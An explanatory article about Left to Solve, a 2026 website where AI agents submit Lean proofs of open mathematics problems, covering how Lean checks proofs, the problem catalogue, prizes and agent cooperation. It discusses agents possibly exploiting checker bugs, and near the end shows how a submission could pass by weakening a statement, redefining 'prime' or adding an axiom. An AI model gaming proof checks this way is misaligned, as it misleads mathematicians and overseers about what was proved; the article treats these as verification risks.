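# Left to Solve: a French student's site where AI agents prove open mathematics problems in Lean

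## What Left to Solve is and how Lean checks a proof

Left to Solve is a website that lists unsolved mathematics problems and invites anyone to set an AI agent to work on one. An AI agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, is a language model that runs programs and works through a task in many steps. The agent writes its proof as code in Lean, a programming language for mathematics, and sends it to the site, where a program checks it without a referee reading it first. According to the site's front page, "a proof checker, not a person, decides whether it counts."

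Guillaume Baud, an 18-year-old engineering student in France, built the site between classes, according to IBTimes UK's *Teenager Builds AI Maths Platform Between Classes* (2026). The Russian daily Kommersant's *Во Франции запустили платформу Left to Solve для решения 60 тыс. задач* (2026) gives the launch date as 26 November 2026. The site's front page that day is consistent with this date, because every Lean proof it counted was less than 24 hours old. Agents belonging to 119 people had taken up problems since midnight.

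Left to Solve is a private project. The front page links to code in Baud's personal account on GitHub, the code-sharing service, and carries an appeal for supporters to pay for the checker and the hosting. On launch day it showed the logo of one sponsor, Diplomètre, and offered further logo places from $50. AutoGPT, one of the older AI-agent projects, soon announced that it would sponsor the site too, the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 (2026) reported in *全球AI数学大会战！48小时攻破2400道难题，幕后竟是18岁少年*. Baud avoids what would otherwise be the largest bill because the site runs no AI of its own, as 林 (2026) notes in *開源平台 Left to Solve 靠分散式 AI 解出逾 2.5 萬道數學題*. Contributors run the agents on their own computers. Many used their personal AI subscriptions for this over the American Thanksgiving weekend, according to Tom's Guide's *AI agents reportedly solved more than 2,600 math problems*.

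The front page is the closest Baud comes to explaining why he built the site, and it appeals mostly to ambition. One heading reads "Be the first person ever to solve it", and below it Baud promises that the solver's name will stay on the problem's page forever, along with the agent and the model that did the work. He also points to cash prizes that other people and institutions have offered for some of the problems, from which the site takes no cut.

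The invitation would have seemed odd a year earlier. In September 2026 an OpenAI model produced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. In October the company posted more than 700 manuscripts on hundreds of problems, and on 20 November Anthropic published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a question about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859. The French mathematician Peyré (2026), in *Le Jour où… « L’IA a fait des maths mieux que moi »*, recounts these events and adds that until the summer his colleagues had had few chances to see such tools at work on their own research topics. All three results came from AI companies, and a less famous finding probably mattered more for a student's website. In May Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, tried agents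 on 353 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and their most capable agent settled nine. A basic agent, which did little more than alternate between running a language model and checking its latest attempt in Lean, settled the same nine. By November anyone could rent an agent able to write Lean. The three leading contributors on Left to Solve's first day used Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 and Gemini 4 Neon.

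### A short theorem in Lean

Lean, now in its fourth version, is a programming language and a proof assistant (a program that checks mathematical arguments written as code). A user first writes a formal statement of the problem, precise enough for a computer to check a proof of it. The user then writes the proof, and every step has to follow from definitions, hypotheses and theorems that Lean already has. Most of these come from Mathlib, the shared library on which most Lean mathematics builds. For example, Mathlib defines "prime number" and contains many proved theorems about primes.

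Take the theorem that every whole number above 1 has a prime factor. On paper the argument is short. Look at the smallest divisor of the number that is greater than 1; for 91 this is 7. That divisor must be prime. If it were not, it would have a still smaller factor above 1, and this factor would also divide the original number, so the divisor would not have been the smallest after all. With Mathlib loaded, the theorem and a proof look like this in Lean:

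```lean
theorem has_prime_factor (n : ℕ) (h : 1 < n) :
    ∃ p : ℕ, Nat.Prime p ∧ p ∣ n := by
  have h1 : n ≠ 1 := by omega
  have h2 : Nat.Prime (Nat.minFac n) := Nat.minFac_prime h1
  have h3 : Nat.minFac n ∣ n := Nat.minFac_dvd n
  exact ⟨Nat.minFac n, h2, h3⟩
```

The first two lines are the formal statement. `has_prime_factor` is only a name. `(n : ℕ)` introduces an arbitrary natural number n, and `(h : 1 < n)` adds the hypothesis that n is greater than 1 and labels it h so that the proof can refer to it. The claim, which comes after the next colon, is that there exists (`∃`) a natural number p such that p is prime and (`∧`) p divides (`∣`) n. `:= by` opens the proof.

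The third line derives from h that n is not 1 and stores this fact as h1. It uses `omega`, an automatic procedure for simple whole-number arithmetic, so the user does not have to explain why a number greater than 1 differs from 1.

In the fourth line, `Nat.minFac n` is Mathlib's name for the smallest divisor of n above 1, and `Nat.minFac_prime` is the Mathlib theorem that this divisor is prime if n is not 1. The theorem works like a function that takes a proof that n is not 1, here `h1`, and returns a proof that the divisor is prime. The fifth line similarly gets a proof from Mathlib that the divisor divides n. The last line supplies what the claim requires, in order: a number, a proof that it is prime and a proof that it divides n.

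The one real idea of the paper argument, the step about a still smaller factor, is already proved in Mathlib, so these six lines, like any later proof, can use it without proving it again.

Lean now expands the proof into a single explicit object, including the detail that `omega` and the other shortcuts left out, and passes it to the kernel, the small core program that checks every step. This check is similar to type checking in programming languages, which sort data into types, such as whole numbers or text, and don't allow operations on data of the wrong type. In Lean, a statement is itself a type, and a proof is an object of that type. The kernel checks only that the object has the right type, so it makes no difference whether a person or a language model wrote the proof. Since the output of `omega` goes through the kernel too, a bug in `omega` cannot by itself get a false theorem accepted.

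### What Lean accepts and what it rejects

If someone changed the last line to `exact ⟨n, h2, h3⟩`, offering n itself as the prime factor, Lean would stop with an error. The claim would then need a proof that n is prime, but h2 proves only that the smallest divisor of n greater than 1 is prime. For n = 7 that divisor is n itself, so a human reader with only small examples in mind might miss the mistake.

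Suppose instead that the author deletes the hypothesis `(h : 1 < n)`. Then `omega` fails in the third line because n could now be 1. No other proof would work either, since the statement is now false: 1 has no prime factor. But the error message looks much like the one for a faulty proof of a true statement. The author learns from a rejection that this proof does not work, but not whether another one might.

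Lean also has a way to leave a proof out. An author can replace all four lines of the proof with the single word `sorry`, a placeholder for a missing proof, and the file will still compile. Lean merely prints a warning that the declaration uses `sorry`. Mathematicians find this useful while they sketch a long argument and want to fill the gaps later. It is also the usual way to set a problem for someone else. lean-eval's *Lean AI formalization leaderboard*, a public benchmark of hard problems in Lean, displays theorem statements with this very warning, and the competitors have to supply the proofs. Goldbach's conjecture from 1742, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, needs no more room than the theorem about prime factors:

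```lean
theorem goldbach (n : ℕ) (h : 2 < n) (he : Even n) :
    ∃ p q : ℕ, Nat.Prime p ∧ Nat.Prime q ∧ p + q = n := by
  sorry
```

Lean accepts this without an error, but the problem has only been stated in Lean and is still unsolved. A site checking submissions must therefore confirm both that the file compiles and that no `sorry` remains, even in an auxiliary lemma far from the main theorem. Lean's `#print axioms` command lists every unproved assumption a theorem rests on, and a hidden `sorry` appears there as `sorryAx`.

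Deleting `Nat.Prime p ∧` from the second line of the first example weakens the statement to the claim that some number divides n. Since 1 divides everything, the one-line proof `exact ⟨1, one_dvd n⟩` is enough. Lean accepts it with only a warning that the proof never uses the hypothesis h, which doesn't affect the proof's validity. The kernel has made no mistake, because the proof does prove the statement it was given. But the theorem, still named `has_prime_factor`, no longer states the result people cared about, that n has a prime factor.

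### The same checks on 17 million lines

A reader can see all this at a glance in six lines, but the proof of the Riemann hypothesis is far too long for that. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released his proof as about 17 million lines of Lean. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, recounts his explanation that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Eight days before the release, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had published four questions to ask of any such proof. Within a day of the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities (2026) answered yes to all four in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

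Buzzard first asked whether the formal statement means what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. It does, since the statement was already in Mathlib and experts in Lean and number theory had checked it carefully. The next question was whether the code compiles, and dozens of people reported that it did. The code also had to prove that exact statement and not a similar one. To check this, volunteers wrote a separate file containing only Mathlib's statement, and two independent tools compared it with the final theorem in Alpöge's library. The proof could still have exploited a bug in Lean's kernel, but several other checkers, some written by outside contributors and in different programming languages, also accepted it.

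That last worry used to be mostly academic. In *Riemann con leche*, a Lean developer's account of the episode, Breitner (2026) explains that Lean's developers have long advised users to run a proof through several external checkers as well as the kernel, in the hope that they won't all share the same bug. For years, very few serious bugs turned up. In 2026 AI models became very good at finding them, and a short spike of discoveries followed in the Lean kernel and other checkers. Some people began to wonder whether an agent told to prove a theorem might exploit a bug if that was easier than doing the mathematics. Breitner has not yet seen an agent try this without being explicitly asked to. The developers responded anyway. They now maintain a public arena of 36 checkers, and Breitner wrote a new one, `con-leche`, which has a formal proof of its own correctness and was among the checkers that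 accepted the Riemann hypothesis proof.

A kernel bug, then, is probably the smallest concern for an ordinary submission to a website. Programs can deal with three of Buzzard's four questions, but the other, whether the formal statement means what it should, needs somebody who understands the problem. For the Riemann hypothesis, specialists had checked this in advance, but they had only one statement to check. Left to Solve, by contrast, opened with nearly two thousand open problems stated in Lean.

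On 29 November Kommersant gave that number, or one close to it, a different meaning when it reported that agents had found solutions to nearly 2,000 problems and that Lean had verified them. On launch day, the front page of Left to Solve gave 1,939 as the number of open problems that had a formal statement and were waiting for a proof, like the Goldbach example above. It also listed 0 open problems solved there so far and 368 Lean proofs, "mostly of known results". The newspaper may have mistaken one figure for the other, or it may have used a later total from the page, which was changing quickly, since 新智元 also put the solved problems above 2,400 on 29 November. Even if the newspaper reported a later total correctly, that would not settle what "solved" meant. A proof that Lean accepts may answer an open question, put a long-known theorem into code, or prove something slightly different from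 what the problem asked. Number 10's *SP-03* (2026), a critical blog post of 2 December, complained that many of the accepted submissions had already turned out to be of the last kind. How much the agents achieved in those first days depends on which of these the site was counting.

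## Which problems the site lists and what it calls open

On launch day Baud advertised 57,410 open problems. Of these, 1,939 had a formal statement. Agents could not submit proofs for the other 55,471, which did not have one yet. Left to Solve also listed 1,986 known results, theorems that mathematicians have proved on paper but not yet in Lean, which brought the catalogue to 59,396 entries.

| Entries on 26 November 2026 | Stated in Lean | Not yet stated in Lean | Total |
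|---|---|---|---|
| Open problems | 1,939 | 55,471 | 57,410 |
| Known results without a Lean proof | 1,986 | 0 | 1,986 |
| Whole catalogue | 3,925 | 55,471 | 59,396 |

Baud introduced the list as open conjectures "stated in Lean 4", but only about one in thirty entries fit that description. Slightly more than half of the entries that agents could prove were known results, which helps explain why known results made up most of the first day's proofs.

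The front page showed 50,913 open problems on 29 November, according to 新智元, and 45,232 on 2 December, when Number 10 quoted it. News reports at the time gave about 2,600 solved problems, which would explain less than half of the drop, so Baud had probably removed or reclassified thousands of entries. He also added new ones, since the whole catalogue had grown to 62,712 entries by 8 December, according to 林.

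### Where the problems come from

The catalogue's search menu offers 25 source labels. One of the best known is the collection of problems posed by Paul Erdős, which the mathematician Thomas Bloom keeps at erdosproblems.com. It is fairly small, with 1,221 problems in October, 645 of them open (Willems, 2026, *Erdős problems in the AI era*). Another source is the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), where contributors who notice a pattern often add a small conjecture to the sequence's entry. Group theorists have collected their unsolved problems in the Kourovka Notebook since 1965, and Ben Green, a mathematician at Oxford, keeps a list of 100 problems. Baud also included conjectures from preprints and Wikipedia, and questions from MathOverflow, where research mathematicians ask each other for help, and Mathematics Stack Exchange, which is also open to students and amateurs.

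The front page does not give the number of problems from each source. Six of the labels, covering the Erdős problems, the OEIS, Wikipedia and the two question sites, are marked "not formalized". Because the Erdős collection is small, most of the 55,471 problems without a formal statement probably come from the OEIS and the question sites.

The 3,925 entries in Lean come from Formal Conjectures, a public library that Google DeepMind has run since May 2025. Its contributors state mathematical problems in Lean and leave the proofs as `sorry`. The library had 2,615 statements in May 2026, 1,029 of them open. By the autumn it had 7,559, according to its maintainers' paper, *Formal Conjectures* (2026). Of these, 1,642 were open problems, 2,923 were research results already proved on paper, and 2,994 were supporting statements, mostly small tests of definitions. The library's licence lets anyone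 copy its contents.

Baud seems to have done so on a large scale. The name of one entry on his site, `Erdos723.erdos_723.variants.eq_12`, follows the library's way of naming theorems, as in `erdos_1054.parts.iii`. All nine source collections that the paper lists by name also appear in his search menu, including one called simply "Papers". The library had 1,642 open problems and 1,689 research results with a proof on paper but no recorded proof in Lean. The site's figures are 1,939 and 1,986, each 297 higher, presumably by coincidence. The library could therefore have supplied about 85 percent of the site's statements in each group. The true share may be higher, because the library was growing and probably had more to copy by late November. Baud does little to hide his use of others' work, and his menu has a page of letters to "the authors we build on".

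Taking the statements from the library was a sensible shortcut, because people who know both Lean and the relevant mathematics review every contribution, though the maintainers have still had to correct 291 faulty statements. Baud also adopted the library's decisions about which problems are open.

### What "open" means

The *Formal Conjectures* guide for contributors defines an open research problem as one "for which there is no solution accepted by the community". A problem therefore stops being open when experts accept a proof on paper, even if nobody has written that proof in Lean. The definition does not require that the problem be old, or that anyone has worked on it or would care about the answer. On his front page, Baud makes the stronger claim that every open problem on the site "has resisted mathematicians for years, often decades."

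Many entries are variants: special cases, weaker versions or generalisations of another problem. The library's maintainers encourage variants and give Hadamard matrices as an example. These are square tables of +1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their places. The general conjecture is that such a table exists for every size divisible by 4. Mathematicians know it holds for all sizes up to 664, so the first open case is 668. A contributor can enter the general conjecture, the known cases and the case of 668 as three statements, two of them open. A proof of the general conjecture would settle both open entries, while a table of size 668 would settle only the entry for that size.

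Because variants are counted as separate entries, there are more open entries than separate questions. In the autumn, the library had 827 open statements from the Erdős collection, while Bloom's site had about 645 open problems, some of which had no Lean statement. Variants also make it easy to misread a success, because solving one usually does not solve the Erdős problem whose number it carries. All five entries that Baud listed as the easiest open problems were variants of Erdős problems.

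Other entries are open mainly because few people have looked at them. A contributor to the OEIS may compute the first few dozen terms of a sequence, add a conjecture about the rest and move on. Another source on Baud's list, Written on the Wall II, consists of conjectures about graphs that a computer program generated. A question on Mathematics Stack Exchange may have no answer because nobody who knew the answer came across it. The word "resisted" does not fit such cases well, since a problem can be called open whether or not anyone has tried hard to solve it. When the research group Epoch AI introduced *FrontierMath*: Open Problems, its own benchmark of unsolved problems, it raised a similar doubt about the Erdős problems that AI systems had already solved, asking "How hard had humans previously tried to solve them?"

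Other problems have already been solved without the list's keeper noticing. Bloom warns that a problem's open status reflects "the current belief of the owner of this website", and he asks readers to search the literature before they put much effort into a solution. In an online discussion among Lean users (Stephan, Dillies and colleagues, 2026) about a new paper on the subject, Yaël Dillies thought the paper used a lot of words to say that "Thomas Bloom doesn't know every single relevant article that has ever been published".

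The library's maintainers froze a set of 100 open statements as a benchmark and have since reclassified 17 of them as solved. Thirteen now have a Lean proof, one followed from a newly solved conjecture, and three had already been settled in the literature. At the same 3% rate, about 60 of the 1,939 open problems in Lean on Left to Solve would have had a published answer before the site opened. This estimate is rough because the sample is small, and it includes only the cases that somebody noticed. The rate could well be higher among the 55,471 other problems, many of which have probably not been checked by an expert.

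### The difficulty score and the plane of order 12

The site gives each problem a difficulty from 1 to 100, which it calls "an estimate", but the front page does not explain how Baud arrives at it. The top of the scale looks reasonable, since P ≠ NP and the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture, both Clay prize problems, score 100. The "quickest wins" listed at the bottom score 5 and 6. These must be known results, because the scores for open problems start at 37. One of them, a small statement from quantum theory, was among the two entries with the most agents at work on launch day.

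Four open problems share that lowest score of 37, and one of them, whether a projective plane of order 12 exists, is badly misplaced there.

A finite projective plane consists of finitely many points, grouped into sets called lines. Any two points lie on exactly one common line, and any two lines meet at exactly one point. In a plane of order n, every line has n + 1 points and every point lies on n + 1 lines. Each of the n + 1 lines through a given point contains n other points, so the plane has 1 + n(n + 1) = n² + n + 1 points. It has the same number of lines. The smallest plane has order 2, with seven points and seven lines of three points each. A plane of order 12 would have 157 points and 157 lines of 13 points each.

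Mathematicians can construct a plane for every order that is a power of a prime, such as 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 8 and 9. Erdős Problem 723 is whether planes of any other order exist. In 1949 Bruck and Ryser ruled out many candidates by proving that if n leaves a remainder of 1 or 2 when divided by 4, a plane of order n can exist only if n is the sum of two squares. There is no plane of order 6, because 6 leaves a remainder of 2 and is not the sum of two squares. The theorem does not rule out 10, which is 1 + 9, and it does not apply to 12, which is divisible by 4.

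In the late 1980s Clement Lam and his colleagues settled order 10 by computer. They split the question into a huge number of cases, searched them exhaustively and found no plane. Bright recounts in *A Resolution of Lam's Problem via Satisfiability Solvers* that they wrote special programs for the search and that nobody verified these independently. MathWorld's references for the result include a 1988 New York Times article headlined "Is a Math Proof a Proof If No One Can Check It?" Bright's team later redid the work by translating the question into formulas of Boolean logic, and their programs produced certificates that other people can check.

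Order 12 requires a much larger search than order 10. A plane can be written as a table with a row for each line and a column for each point, with a 1 where the point lies on the line and a 0 elsewhere. This table has 12,321 cells for order 10 and 24,649 for order 12. The number of ways to fill it grows exponentially with the number of cells, so doubling the cells far more than doubles the work, even if clever arguments remove most of the cases. *On projective planes of order 12 with a collineation group of order 9* (Akiyama and Suetake, 2009) spends thirty pages on just the planes with a group of nine symmetries. It narrows down what the symmetry could look like but does not rule such planes out.

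A plane of order 12, if one exists, would be easy to check in Lean, since the proof could list its 157 lines. A proof that none exists might have to include an enormous search in a form that Lean's kernel can check. An estimate that took this history into account would be unlikely to place the question among the easiest open problems. Perhaps the score starts low for anything labelled as a variant, which would explain why variants fill the list of easiest open problems. Special cases are often easier than the general problem, but 12 is the smallest order for which nobody has been able to decide whether a plane exists.

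### Who pays the prizes

Baud advertised four prizes of $1,000,000 each and 65 Erdős prizes worth $31,070 in total, the largest being $10,000. A link below these figures read "98 prize problems", 29 more than the 69 prizes advertised, possibly because variants of a prize problem have separate entries.

Erdős offered rewards for hundreds of his problems, from $25 to thousands of dollars, depending on how hard he thought they were. In 1974 he paid his first large sum, $1,000, to the Hungarian mathematician Endre Szemerédi (Quanta Magazine, 2017). Erdős died in 1996, and the Combinatorics Foundation now honours his offers "within reason". According to the foundation's *Erdős Problems*, Erdős must have recorded the reward in one of his own publications, and the solution must appear in a reputable peer-reviewed journal, with no earlier solution published in a similar venue. An agent's owner therefore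 gets nothing if an overlooked journal article had already solved the problem. Even a new solution brings no legal right to the money, because the foundation can pay all, part or none of a reward.

The million-dollar prizes come from the Clay Mathematics Institute, which chose seven Millennium Prize Problems in 2000 and set aside $7 million for them. The institute alone decides who receives a prize (Clay Mathematics Institute, 2022), and it refuses solutions sent to it directly. A solution must first appear in a refereed journal or similar publication. The institute considers an award only after at least two more years have passed and mathematicians broadly accept the solution, as Naru News explains in *What are the Millennium Prize Problems* (2026). It has awarded one prize so far, to Grigori Perelman in 2010 for the Poincaré conjecture, but he declined the money. The award came more than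 seven years after he first put his work online.

This slow procedure explains why Kommersant wrote of six unsolved Millennium problems on the site when Baud advertised four. The newspaper counted every problem for which the institute has not awarded a prize, including the Riemann hypothesis, despite Anthropic's proof. Baud did not name his four on the front page, but the number fits if he left out the Riemann hypothesis, the Navier–Stokes problem and the Poincaré conjecture. That leaves P versus NP, the Hodge conjecture, the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture and the Yang–Mills problem from particle physics. OpenAI has solved half of the Yang–Mills problem, as 陳 (2026) reports in *7道百萬數學題 AI宣稱攻下2道半*. It proved in Lean that the theory exists, but the institute pays only if the second half, the "mass gap", is also settled.

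According to 新智元, the site advertised five Clay prizes by 29 November. Baud may have put Navier–Stokes back on the list. OpenAI's September proof showed that a moving fluid can "blow up" in finite time when an outside force acts on it. The official problem allows such a force, but critics considered OpenAI's specially designed one a loophole, and the company has said it will not claim the prize. On 20 November Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, announced a proof for the case without an outside force. When 陳 wrote about it nine days later, they had not yet released the computer calculations it depends on.

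## How an agent takes a problem and submits a proof

Anyone can join Left to Solve by copying one line of text from its front page into an AI agent. The line tells the agent to read and follow a file of instructions on the site. Left to Solve suggests Claude Code, Codex, Cursor or Gemini CLI, but any agent that can use a shell, the program that runs typed commands on a computer, will work. The user doesn't need to know Lean or the mathematics but does need to trust the site, because the agent will be following a stranger's instructions on the user's own machine.

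The agent can choose a problem itself. A user who wants a particular one copies a line from its page, and the agent then gets "a brief with everything known about it". The agent reserves the problem, starts work on the user's computer and checks in with the site every few minutes. The site uses these check-ins to show which problems have an agent on them, and presumably also to detect when a user has closed the laptop and the problem is free again. A reservation doesn't keep other agents out entirely. At one moment on launch day, 75 agents were working on 71 problems.

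On 27 November an agent belonging to Slash Digital Lab and running Claude Opus 5.5 proved a 2011 conjecture about the OEIS sequence A167481. 新智元 found the case in the project's public records on GitHub. The conjecture involves central binomial coefficients, which count the ways to choose half of an even number of objects (6 ways for four objects, for example). Each term of the sequence is a weighted sum with alternating signs, and the conjecture was that the terms follow a recurrence, a rule for computing each term from earlier ones. The agent broke the sum down into two lemmas and finished the 37-line Lean proof with standard identities and some algebra.

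An agent with Lean on its owner's computer can test a proof many times before submitting it, by compiling the file, reading the error message and trying again. The site then compiles the proof publicly, because a contributor could be mistaken or lying about the result of their own test. If Lean accepts the file, the proof counts, although this shows only that it proves the formal statement.

### Splitting a hard problem

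For a harder problem, one agent, which 新智元 calls the chief architect, can prove in Lean that the theorem follows from several smaller statements, leaving those statements unproved. Other agents then take them on as separate tasks. Once Lean has accepted a proof of each, the original theorem is proved. Agents split 46 problems into smaller steps on launch day. 新智元 illustrates the method with Erdős Problem 999, the Duffin–Schaeffer conjecture, which concerns how closely fractions approximate most real numbers. Two mathematicians proved it in 2019 in a 57-page paper, and an agent running Claude Sonnet 5.5 has now submitted a Lean proof to the site.

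A shorter theorem shows how the pieces fit together. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Prove2Me*, describe an older website of that name where agents cooperate in a similar way, and their example is a theorem that Hao Huang proved in 2019. It is about the corners of a cube in n dimensions. There are 2ⁿ corners, and two of them are neighbours if an edge joins them. According to the theorem, any set of more than half the corners contains one with at least √n neighbours in the set. In four dimensions, for instance, any nine of the 16 corners include one with at least two neighbours among the other eight. The proof rests on three lemmas about matrices and their eigenvalues (the factors by which a matrix stretches certain vectors):

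1. Huang's matrix has a row and a column for each corner, with 1 or −1 where two corners are neighbours and 0 elsewhere. Half of its eigenvalues are √n and the other half are −√n.
2. If one keeps only the rows and columns for a set of more than half the corners, the largest eigenvalue of the smaller matrix is still at least √n.
3. Some corner in the set has at least as many neighbours there as the largest eigenvalue of that smaller matrix.

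Together, the lemmas imply that some corner has at least √n neighbours. The first agent writes only this last step in Lean and imports the lemmas, which may still be unproved. Three other agents can then each prove one lemma without reading the others' work.

A bad plan wastes effort, but it can't produce a false theorem. If one of the smaller statements is false, nobody will be able to prove it, and the original problem stays unsolved. On Prove2Me, an agent can also submit a disproof (a proof of the statement's negation) so that others know to stop trying.

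### The Graveyard

Left to Solve publishes failed attempts on a page called the Graveyard, which lists "every attempt handed back, and why". The wording suggests that the page includes attempts that agents gave up on as well as proofs that Lean rejected. Giving up was probably more common. On launch day, Lean had rejected at most 163 proofs. Agents had taken 1,109 problems but sent only 520 proofs, and 71 problems still had an agent at work. If each proof was for a different problem, agents had dropped roughly 500 problems without sending anything.

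The reasons are useful because a failed attempt alone doesn't show whether, for example, the agent needed a hint or the lemma was false. *Maestro* (Zhou, 2026) tests a system in which agents report why they failed. A coordinating agent that sees the whole proof then decides whether to guide them, correct a lemma or replace part of the plan. With Claude Opus 5, the system proved 34 of 48 research-level theorems, while Claude Code alone proved 19. Some of that gain must come from the coordinator, which the Graveyard lacks. On Left to Solve, the next agent benefits only if it reads the old reports, perhaps as part of its brief.

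The Graveyard also partly addresses a common complaint about AI mathematics. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, quote the mathematician Terence Tao: "Successes are announced and failures are not." Without the failures, nobody can calculate a success rate. Baud publishes the number of problems taken as well as the number of proofs, so outsiders can at least estimate one. The Graveyard may not be his own idea. Amichai and Lior's site, which includes *An agent in the attack*, has agents working on P versus NP, and it also has a Graveyard and nearly the same menu. It is unclear which site came first.

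### The first day's traffic and the leaderboard

The launch-day figures cover the hours since midnight UTC. Agents belonging to 119 people took 1,109 problems and submitted 520 proofs, of which Lean accepted 357. Each person's agents averaged about nine problems and three accepted proofs. Agents submitted about 47 proofs for every 100 problems they took. Lean accepted 69 percent of the proofs, or about 32 for every 100 problems taken.

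These rates are rough because two agents could take the same problem, one agent could send several proofs, and some attempts were still under way. Most accepted proofs were of known results, so a success rate of about one in three is weak evidence of an agent's chances with an open problem.

The site grew quickly, and by 29 November, 334 agents were working on 302 problems at the same time, according to 新智元. Idle agents were then working together on Erdős Problem 142, which carries the $10,000 prize. The problem is to find how many whole numbers up to N one can choose without including, say, three or four that are evenly spaced.

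Four contributors appeared on the front page's first leaderboard, which credits each proof to the owner of the agent:

| Contributor | Agent | Model | Points | Problems taken | Lean proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genbox | Claude Code | Claude Opus 5.5 | 1,224 | 220 | 85 |
| Deldor14 | Codex | GPT-6 | 1,091 | 65 | 45 |
| TheWaler | Antigravity | Gemini 4 Neon | 818 | 43 | 28 |
| mattdorman | Antigravity | Gemini 4 Carbon | 270 | 19 | 12 |

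These four people supplied 170 of the 368 Lean proofs on the site, or 46 percent. Genbox earned about 14 points per proof and TheWaler about 29, probably because harder problems are worth more.

The table is a poor basis for comparing models. Genbox's agents completed 39 percent of the problems they took and Deldor14's completed 69 percent, but the two may have chosen very different problems. The model names also seem to come from the contributors or their agents, since the leaderboard spells them in several styles. The site can't verify them because the models run elsewhere. Baud later published a comparison based on 757 solved problems with a named model, and Claude was far ahead. 新智元 points out that this partly reflects how many people use Claude Code. Nearly all of the top ten contributors used it.

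### Who pays for what

Contributors pay for the models, even if their agent fails. The cost of an attempt depends heavily on the problem. Adamczewski and Bloom allowed each model $300 per problem in their test on open Erdős problems, but a 37-line proof probably costs far less.

Supporters and sponsors pay for hosting and checking. Checking a proof usually costs much less than finding it, but the site has to check every submission, including the bad ones. This can become a burden, as it did for unsorry, an earlier project in which agents write Lean proofs. It rents computers for its heavy checks, and the bill grows in proportion to the number of submissions. Its developers had to queue proofs and release them only when there was room. They later roughly halved the computing needed for a typical submission by having a second, independent program do part of the check.

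Neither budget covers judging what an accepted proof is worth. Number 10 complained that thousands of machine-accepted proofs still "require further adjudication". Unless Baud finds people to do this, mathematicians who never asked for the proofs will have to.

### How strangers can work together

The developers of unsorry call it "SETI@Home but for maths proofs". In SETI@home, volunteers lent their computers to a search for radio signals from extraterrestrial life. A computer could be faulty or its owner dishonest, so the organisers sent the same data to more than one volunteer and compared the answers. Once Lean has accepted a proof, nobody has to repeat the search, and other contributors can use the theorem without reading the proof or knowing anything about its author.

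Chris Barlow, who describes himself as "an infrastructure guy, not a developer", started unsorry on 10 June 2026 and had a first version seven hours later. In less than two weeks it had 2,349 verified proofs from eight human contributors and their agents. The project's tasks, reservations and proofs are all files in one shared code repository, with no central server to hand out work. An agent reserves a task by adding a file, and the reservation expires after a set time. If the agent fails, it splits the task into smaller lemmas for others. If it succeeds, the project's checker runs Lean again, looks for `sorry` and unapproved axioms, and adds the proof to a shared library automatically.

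Later proofs can build on that library. One of its early theorems was Nicomachus's formula, 1³ + 2³ + … + n³ = (1 + 2 + … + n)², which wasn't in Mathlib. Within minutes, an agent used it to prove a formula for 1 + 2 + … + n. Both are school mathematics, and the developers say they haven't yet tested how difficult a theorem the method can handle. The number 2,349 is therefore evidence that strangers' agents can share work at this scale, but not that they can do hard mathematics.

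Prove2Me has taken on much larger theorems. A user connects an agent with almost the same kind of line as on Left to Solve, but the work is divided into "missions", each of which usually turns one known paper or textbook chapter into Lean. In August a team of Claude agents used it to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. According to Anthropic, they took 11 days and wrote 13 million lines of Lean. DAPLab (2026), the Columbia University laboratory behind the site, reports that earlier attempts without Prove2Me failed because agents lost track of their work and duplicated one another's. Lean can reject a wrong proof but can't determine which lemma an agent should prove next. Prove2Me helps by recording which theorems depend on which and letting agents search for results they can reuse. The Fermat project is weaker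 evidence about cooperation among strangers, since one company's models did the proving.

Left to Solve differs from both projects mainly in its choice of problems. It lists thousands of separate problems, most of them unsolved. Most of Prove2Me's missions rebuild existing proofs, although it also lists some open problems, and DAPLab's *Prove2Me* (2026) mentions the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture.

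Prove2Me also involves people more closely at the start. Whoever proposes a mission has to confirm each of its central statements individually, and a moderator reviews the mission before agents begin. To help people who can't read Lean, a separate agent translates each formal statement back into ordinary mathematics without seeing the original, and the person compares the translation with the original. Agents can then add any number of their own lemmas without review. A badly chosen lemma may be useless, but it cannot change the meaning of the theorem that people approved.

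## When the formal statement differs from the question asked

An agent's proof answers the question on a Left to Solve problem page only if it is valid, it proves the formal statement that the site registered for the problem, and that statement is faithful, meaning that it asks what the original problem asked. A visitor who reads that Lean accepted a proof will probably assume that the agent answered the question. Terence Tao separated the same three conditions in August in *Palomar*, a post on his blog *What's new* that announced a registry of mathematics verified in Lean. He warned that checking them is not trivial, especially for people who don't know Lean well.

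Lean's kernel checks that the proof is valid. To confirm that it proves the registered statement, another program has to compare the agent's file with a trusted copy. Someone who knows the problem has to judge whether that statement is faithful to the original, because the original is usually written in English and its author may have left something unsaid. The Lean reference manual warns that a valid proof may still prove something its reader did not have in mind.

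### Comparing a proof with a trusted copy

Suppose an agent submits a file that ends with a theorem called `goldbach`. The file compiles and contains no `sorry`. The agent may still have weakened the theorem, as in the version of `has_prime_factor` that no longer mentioned primes. It may have kept the wording but redefined "prime" so that every number counts as one. Or it may have added this near the top:

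```lean
axiom shortcut (n : ℕ) (h : 2 < n) (he : Even n) :
    ∃ p q : ℕ, Nat.Prime p ∧ Nat.Prime q ∧ p + q = n
```

An axiom is a statement that Lean accepts without proof. With this one in place, the single line `exact shortcut n h he` proves Goldbach's conjecture.

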